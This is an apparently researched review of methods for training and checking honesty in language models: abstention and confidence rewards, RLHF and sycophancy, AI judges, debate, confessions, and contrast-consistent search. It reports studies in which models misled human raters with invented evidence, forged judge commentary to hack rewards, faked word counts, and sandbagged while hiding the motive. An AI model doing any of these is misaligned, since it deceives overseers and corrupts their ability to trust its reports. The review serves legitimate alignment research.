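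*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule for t = 0.5. The training algorithm has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group consists of one false answer and one "I don't know". Under a right-or-wrong reward both get −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. If abstaining gets 0, the average is −0.5 and training shifts the model towards abstaining.

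They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two rewards fixed. If abstaining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2c − 1 > a, so the confidence threshold is (1 + a)/2. An abstention reward of +0.5 gives a threshold of 0.75 and has the same effect as the penalty of 3, because their algorithm is unaffected by adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by the same positive number. The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a question set called CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The last two columns give points per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points.

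| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (right-or-wrong) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Before training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. All four rewards improved both figures, but right-or-wrong grading barely reduced false answers and almost eliminated abstention. Setting the abstention reward at 0 produced half as many false answers as right-or-wrong grading, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which already implies a threshold of 0.5. For a developer who thinks a false answer is three times as bad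 as a right one is good, an abstention reward of +0.5 works better.

The models also seem to abstain more often on questions they are likely to get wrong. Between the last two rows, abstentions rise by 9.7 points and right answers fall by 6.1, so about 63% of the answers given up would have been right. Ideally, that share would be between 50% and 75%, since only answers with confidence between the two thresholds should become abstentions. The comparison is rough because the rows come from separate training runs. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained on right-or-wrong grading gave false answers to nearly all of them.

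Right-or-wrong training can increase false answers when the model has no documents to consult. Averaged over four question sets, it raised Llama's share of false answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, while right answers rose only from 32.1% to 36.7%. When abstaining earned a reward of 0, false answers fell to 20.5% and right answers to 31.0%.

### Rewards for stated confidence

An answer given under an abstention rule does not reveal whether the model is 76% or 99% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to state its confidence as a number alongside its answer. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

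y − (q − y)²,

where the second term is the Brier loss. For an answer whose real chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model maximises this by stating q = p, which leaves p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first term, a model could reduce its Brier loss to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70% has an expected loss of 0.21. The same trick works with the logarithmic score even when the developer adds a point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. A strictly proper rule can thus train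 a model to give false answers while stating its confidence honestly. Adding the point for correctness prevents this with the Brier score because the Brier loss never exceeds 1, the value of a right answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. They also measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

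| Tested on | Reward used in training | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | Right-or-wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | With Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

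The Brier term barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. Little of the improvement in calibration came from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

As with any Brier loss, errors in the labels distort the confidence the model learns to state. The HotpotQA experiment used exact text matching. If the matcher rejects correct answers that are worded unusually, training rewards the model for understating its confidence in such answers.

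### Claims checked by search

A request such as "write a biography of this chemist" has no single reference answer, so a developer can instead search for documents about each claim in the response and reward the claims that the documents support. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal of this type, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which uses a binary reward based on retrieved documents.

Long answers make the choice of reward harder. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, but note that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If each of the twenty claims in a biography independently has a 95% chance of being true, the whole biography is free of errors only about 36% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward therefore pushes the model towards very short answers. Rewarding the average accuracy of the claims has a similar effect, because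 the model can raise the average by stating only the obvious. Applying the t/(1 − t) penalty to each claim avoids both problems in principle, because the model then gains by including every relevant claim whose chance of being true is above t, and loses by including any other.

A search-based reward still measures agreement with retrieved documents, which Wei and colleagues point out can be noisy or factually wrong. If many web pages repeat a myth, repeating the myth earns a higher reward, and a model trained on the same pages can learn to predict this. Friedl and colleagues proved that the best-scoring policy is dishonest when mistakes are learnable in this way. A true claim about an obscure person may also have no support online. The developer has to choose between punishing unsupported claims, which discourages true but obscure statements, and letting them pass, which allows inventions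 that nobody has written about.

Giving a model search results when it answers does not fix a reward that favours guessing. In the TruthRL experiments, documents raised untrained Llama's average share of right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its share of false answers stayed at about 54%. Kalai and colleagues explain that under right-or-wrong grading, a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful. Search also may not help with reasoning errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in each of ten trials.

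A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. With documents available, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on right-or-wrong grading gave false answers to 37.0% of HotpotQA questions and 73.7% of questions in MuSiQue, a set that requires more steps of reasoning. These rates may not hold for the much larger systems of 2026.

### Coverage and transfer to other questions

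Benchmarks are a poor guide to how many important questions a developer can check, because their authors choose questions that have known answers. OpenAI's October release is a better guide for mathematics, the field best suited to automatic checking. More than half of the release's main results still had no formal proof seven weeks later. Outside mathematics and programming, many questions that matter have no answer key when someone asks them. For example, a patient may want to know whether a treatment will work for her, or a company may want to know whether an AI system's plan is safe. The outcome eventually answers some of these questions, but often too late for the person who has to decide.

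For everything else, developers depend on the training to transfer, and results so far vary with the method. Wei and colleagues took models trained on CRAG's factual questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama trained with an abstention reward of 0 got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong, slightly better than before training. They also tried R-Tuning, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to training questions it never got right in 256 attempts. The original model could solve 83.0% of the mathematics problems, but the R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, so it was abstaining even on problems the original could solve.

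The Brier reward of Damani and colleagues transferred better, but only in part. On the six unfamiliar question sets, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.69. But the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, so the stated percentages were far off. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples of a new type of question could correct the percentages by measuring how often answers at each stated confidence are right, but this is impossible for questions that nobody can check.

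All of these transfer tests used questions with answer keys, because the researchers could not have scored them otherwise. The tests show that caution learned on trivia sometimes carries over to mathematics and sometimes does not. They provide much weaker evidence about questions the evaluator cannot check, where an honest model and an evaluation simulator would begin to give different answers.

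## Rewards from human and AI judges

When questions have no answer key, developers usually have people or another language model judge which of the policy's answers are good. A judge can evaluate answers to any question, but its judgments show only what it believes.

### From verdicts to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Asking people about every answer the policy writes during training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

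1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The reward model's loss is the same logarithmic score that pretraining uses, applied to predicting which answer the rater will prefer. If raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time, the reward model minimizes its loss by scoring the flattering answer ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 higher, whether or not that answer is true.

The developer then trains the policy to maximise

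average reward − β × KL penalty,

where the KL penalty is a cost for moving away from a reference model's answers and β sets its weight. The best policy under this objective takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the flattering and plain answers equal probability. With β at 0.05, the best policy prefers the flattering answer by about 55 to 1. A slight leaning among raters can therefore become an almost fixed habit in the model.

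In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model votes eight times on each solution, and the reward is the share of votes in favour.

### What the loss is lowest for

Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.7, and raters accept every true claim but also 20% of false ones. They will accept this claim with probability

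0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

A model trained to state a probability, with a Brier loss against the raters' verdict, minimizes its expected loss by stating 0.76. A developer who knew the raters' error rate could recover the correct probability, since (0.76 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.7. But this correction works only while the error rate stays at 20%, and training rewards the policy for raising it. If the policy can predict which false claims raters will accept, it maximizes its reward by giving the answers they will accept, as Theorem 5.1 implies.

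Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the general formula. Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate exceeds the policy's accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am.

In the example the excess is 0.06, and it could grow to 0.30 if raters came to accept every claim. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If the raters also rejected 10% of true claims, they would accept the example claim with probability 0.69. A pass rate close to the true accuracy therefore does not show that a judge is reliable.

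### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training changes the share of wrong answers that people accept. They trained one model with seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and one to general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code in a similar way. Then 45 evaluators judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

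| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. If raters accepted every true claim, the change in the first row would raise the best report from 0.82 to 0.90 for a claim with a 0.7 chance of being true.

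After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program had passed 58.3%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. These were small models by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

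### Sycophancy

Raters can also reward a model for agreeing with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model puts agreement with the user ahead of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that people who rated answers for Anthropic were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against the resulting reward models sometimes made answers less truthful. A 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues found that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering.

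Researchers disagree about how much of this sycophancy comes from RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to a common measure, the share of answers a model changes when a user objects. Suppose an objection divides the odds a model assigns to its answer by three. A model that was 55% sure falls to 29% and changes its answer. A model that was 95% sure falls to 86% and keeps its answer, even though the objection reduced the odds by the same factor. The paper finds that training after pretraining changes a model's initial confidence in its answers much more than it changes the effect of a user's claim. A developer who sees fewer changed answers after training may therefore have made the model more confident without making it less sycophantic.

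### AI judges

AI judges cost less than people and have fewer limits on their time, but a policy can learn to exploit them too. Zhou had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those judgments. The answer format left the model no room to reason, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy did not change. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead produced no such inflation.

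Adding judges had limited benefit. Zhou had models from three families judge the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. This panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar limit with small models as judges, even though no model had been trained against them. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three 89.61%, because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

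Zhou did find one change that worked. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only when it gets the problem wrong itself. Here the judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so it was far better at the task than the policy it was judging. If developers used the same rule to supervise a model more capable than the judge, it would reject many correct answers.

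The inflation also depends on how often the policy is wrong. When Zhou let the models write out their reasoning and they got most problems right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy fell to around 0.1. But a more capable policy doesn't remove the problem. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. After a while, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert text posing as the judge's commentary, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such text.

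### Persuasion by AI systems

AI systems may also be able to sway human judges in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

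Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can supply. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These experiments concern political opinions, so they don't show how often an AI could convince a judge of a false factual claim. But they give a reason to distrust a judge's approval as a measure of truth when a capable model argues for its own answer and nobody argues back. They also suggest that limiting the length of arguments could protect a judge, though a short argument may leave out what the judge needs to know.

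### Debate

A developer could use a lie detector that reads the policy's activations to warn judges of false answers. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, instead gives a second AI a reason to find the errors. One AI, here called Alice, answers a question, and another, Bob, challenges the answer. They argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner, and whatever one player gains the other loses.

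The central claim is that Alice should do best by telling the truth when the game is at equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching strategies. If her answer is false, Bob can win by showing why. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole answer. If a false claim rests on several smaller ones, at least one of those must be false too. Bob picks it, Alice defends it with still smaller claims, and they continue until they reach one the judge can check. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds can isolate one step in a million-step calculation.

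*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The dispute narrows to how a library function behaves, and then to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

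But the argument for honesty assumes Bob can find the false step. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both players that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong somewhere but not where. He picks a range, she divides it further, and he will probably end up at a small, true claim. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it appeared in early experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

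### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only states how likely the smaller claims are to be true, including how the truth of each depends on the others. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

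In the prime number example, suppose exactly one range contains a factor and neither player knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each a 0.9 chance of being true, while still holding that the number isn't prime. If Alice says that 0.9 is too low for a certain range, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of

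0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also averages zero if she says Bob's probability is too high. She can no longer gain by hiding a flaw where neither player can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can generally produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than she does.

Bob can also cast doubt on a true answer by giving low probabilities to many of its supporting claims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the whole. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some constant ρ. The claim that most published studies support a drug is fairly stable when two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would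 have to be wrong to bring the support down to half. This gives ρ = 4. The method rejects true answers that have only unstable arguments, in order to keep out false ones.

The theorem guarantees that in equilibrium Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. It requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim in her argument and that the argument is stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction δ/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4, five levels and δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees above 95% accuracy, but each condition may fail only about once in 410,000 questions. Training would also have to come extremely close to the equilibrium. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

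The proof assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly. If they misjudge some of those claims in predictable ways, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which one side's case exploited a known bias in human reasoning. Of the 188 judges who didn't base their decision on inconsistencies in the stories, 119 chose that side, compared with 2 of the 8 who did. Eight judges are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge.

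### Experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 human judges and several AI judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, then read the arguments and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one side and answered the judge's questions. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

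| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The adviser argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, so an adviser who convinced everybody would have left the judges at 50% accuracy. Judges did better with debate, but individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time, and part of their gain only brought them back to the 50% they would have reached by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's decline may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

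Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate clearly improved the judge's labels in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A developer can test for both conditions before using debate, at least on questions with known answers. With only five pairs tested, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

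Kenton and colleagues went further and trained with debate. One model played both roles, writing solutions as Alice and criticising them as Bob. Alice received a share r of the judge's votes, and Bob received 1 − r. At its best point in training, the policy solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the policy trained on the judge's votes without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but declined without a critic as training continued. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they couldn't have avoided the decline by stopping in time.

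Debate did not make Bob honest. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training without such limits leads to exploiting the judge by default. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them, and he learned to nitpick. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply in a further turn recovered much of the accuracy lost with the weaker judge. All of these results come from mathematics, where a critic can often point to a definite error, and they may not extend to questions on which evidence is disputed.

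### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the main answer. After giving that answer, the model receives an instruction to write a report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

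With a single combined reward, an honest admission could lower the model's total reward. Rewarding the confession separately prevents this, but the model could still try to fool the judge of the confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect it not to. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick is the better choice. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time. If the model can show how the trick worked, and the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, confessing gets more reward on average than denying. This holds even if the judge is easy to fool, as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

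OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. It is easy to point to one miscounted sentence and to check it.

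Across OpenAI's tests, which it designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If the model misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to real confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

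Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The model became more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective, but its results got worse on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%. The model left out its motive, which is harder to check than its answers.

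The judge matters most where there is no evidence. If a model gives medical advice that it considers false, and nobody can yet check the advice, the judge has little basis for preferring the confession "I did not believe that" to "I gave my best estimate". OpenAI hypothesises that telling the truth is easier for a model than constructing a lie. This might still favour honesty, but the word-counting experiment doesn't test it in such a case. A confession also covers only what the developer asks about. Because confession training rewards the model for reporting a bad answer without penalising the answer itself, OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

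## Losses built on logical consistency

Answer keys and judges require somebody to decide which answers are right, but logic offers a way to start without that decision. Exactly one of the statements "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" must be true. A loss can penalise a probe for breaking this rule even if nobody knows where the diamond is. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known loss of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

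### Contrast-consistent search

CCS trains a probe on a finished language model without changing the model's weights. The method turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token.

One of the two texts is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a probe trained on their activations could easily learn to detect the ending instead of the truth. To prevent this, the researchers average the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. This step, called normalisation, removes whatever the texts in each group have in common.

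The probe computes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one output is near 0. The training loss is the average over all pairs.

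| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues answer a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for the first row, and comparing the result with 0.5. But the loss does not determine whether a high number means "yes" or "no". A probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong both have a loss of zero, as the last two rows show. In their tests, the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels and means that no probe can score below 50%. They also describe a way to choose the reading without labels. If two statements receive opposite verdicts, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The verdict on that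 combined claim therefore shows which verdict means "false", if the model can evaluate combined claims.

The CCS loss also encourages overconfidence, as does scoring a forecast by its absolute distance from the outcome. Suppose a model's information makes "yes" 70% likely. A probe that reports this accurately outputs 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" and has a loss of 0.09, while a probe that outputs 1 and 0 has a loss of zero. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* lists questions on which the model should be uncertain as one of the difficulties for methods of this type.

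Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models released between 2019 and 2021. They left one model out of their averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any overall bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

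In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A developer worried about dishonesty would want a probe that stays accurate when the model's output is wrong. However, models behaved similarly when the answers placed before the question were correct, so the unusual text may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to imitate falsehoods. They did not test models that were lying.

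### How much the loss contributes

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) compared CCS with other losses on five datasets and three models (UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo). These models are far smaller and older than the systems of 2026, so the results don't show how well the method would work today. The last column below shows how much of the gap between a random probe and one trained on labels each method closes.

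| How the probe's direction was chosen | Average accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.9% | 0% |
| CCS | 71.1% | 31% |
| Direction of greatest variation | 73.1% | 41% |
| Best alternative loss, tuned with labels | 75.6% | 51% |
| Training on labels | 86.7% | 100% |

The random probes do surprisingly well, partly because their verdicts depend only on the difference between the activations for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The averaged output exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which happens when the weighted sum is larger for the "Yes" text. Since the texts are otherwise identical and normalisation has removed the general difference between "Yes" and "No", truth is one of the few things the difference could still reflect. Using labels to decide which verdict means "yes" presumably also raises the random score.

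The third row uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most. PCA has no explicit term for logic, but it did slightly better than CCS when applied to these differences. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, it did slightly worse, scoring 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS.

The best alternative, the Midpoint-Displacement loss, has two ingredients. Let D be the average squared distance between the two texts of a pair along the probe's direction, and let M be the average squared size of their sum, which is small when the texts fall on opposite sides of zero and equally far from it. The loss is

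−(1 − λ)D + λM,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ close to 1, it finds directions similar to those of CCS. With λ at 0, it simply maximises D, much as PCA does. Fry and colleagues used labels to find the value that gave the highest accuracy in training, so their 75.6% does not show what a developer could achieve without labels. They think a small number of labelled examples might be enough to choose λ.

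They conclude that the paired data matter more than the exact loss. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, had reached the same conclusion from the original results. But this doesn't mean that logic contributes nothing. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that for any two quantities A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

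Choosing directions with large variation in the differences therefore favours those on which the "Yes" score is high when the "No" score is low. This preference is a loose form of negation consistency, which the researcher introduces by pairing the texts.

The averages also hide some complete failures. On AG News, a set of questions about the topics of news stories, CCS scored between 50% and 59% on every set of activations that Fry and colleagues tried, while labelled probes scored about 95%. The activations contained the answer, but training on the CCS loss did not find it. Confident outputs don't indicate a good probe either. On one set of questions about short passages, a CCS probe on UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input, gave confident outputs but was right 52.3% of the time. The probe on its decoder, which produces the output, stayed close to 0.5 but was right 97.8% of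 the time, so a developer without labels would probably have trusted the encoder probe instead.

CCS also depends on labels to balance its data. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) finds that unbalanced data can make the method fail. Normalisation is one likely reason. Suppose the model represents truth as +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If half the "Yes" texts are true, their average is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. If 90% are true, the average is 0.8, so a true "Yes" text has a value of only 0.2 after subtraction. The variance of the difference between paired texts falls from 4 to 1.44, and other features become easier to find than truth. To avoid this, a developer needs to know roughly how many answers are "yes", which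 may not be possible for questions that nobody can check.

### Other features with the same loss

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea that few features of a language model besides truth would satisfy these consistency rules. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them.

To prove this, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and let the probe's outputs be p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The averaged output is h, so the probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters. The same argument works for any other rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0. For ten questions, each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers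 has a probe with a loss of zero.

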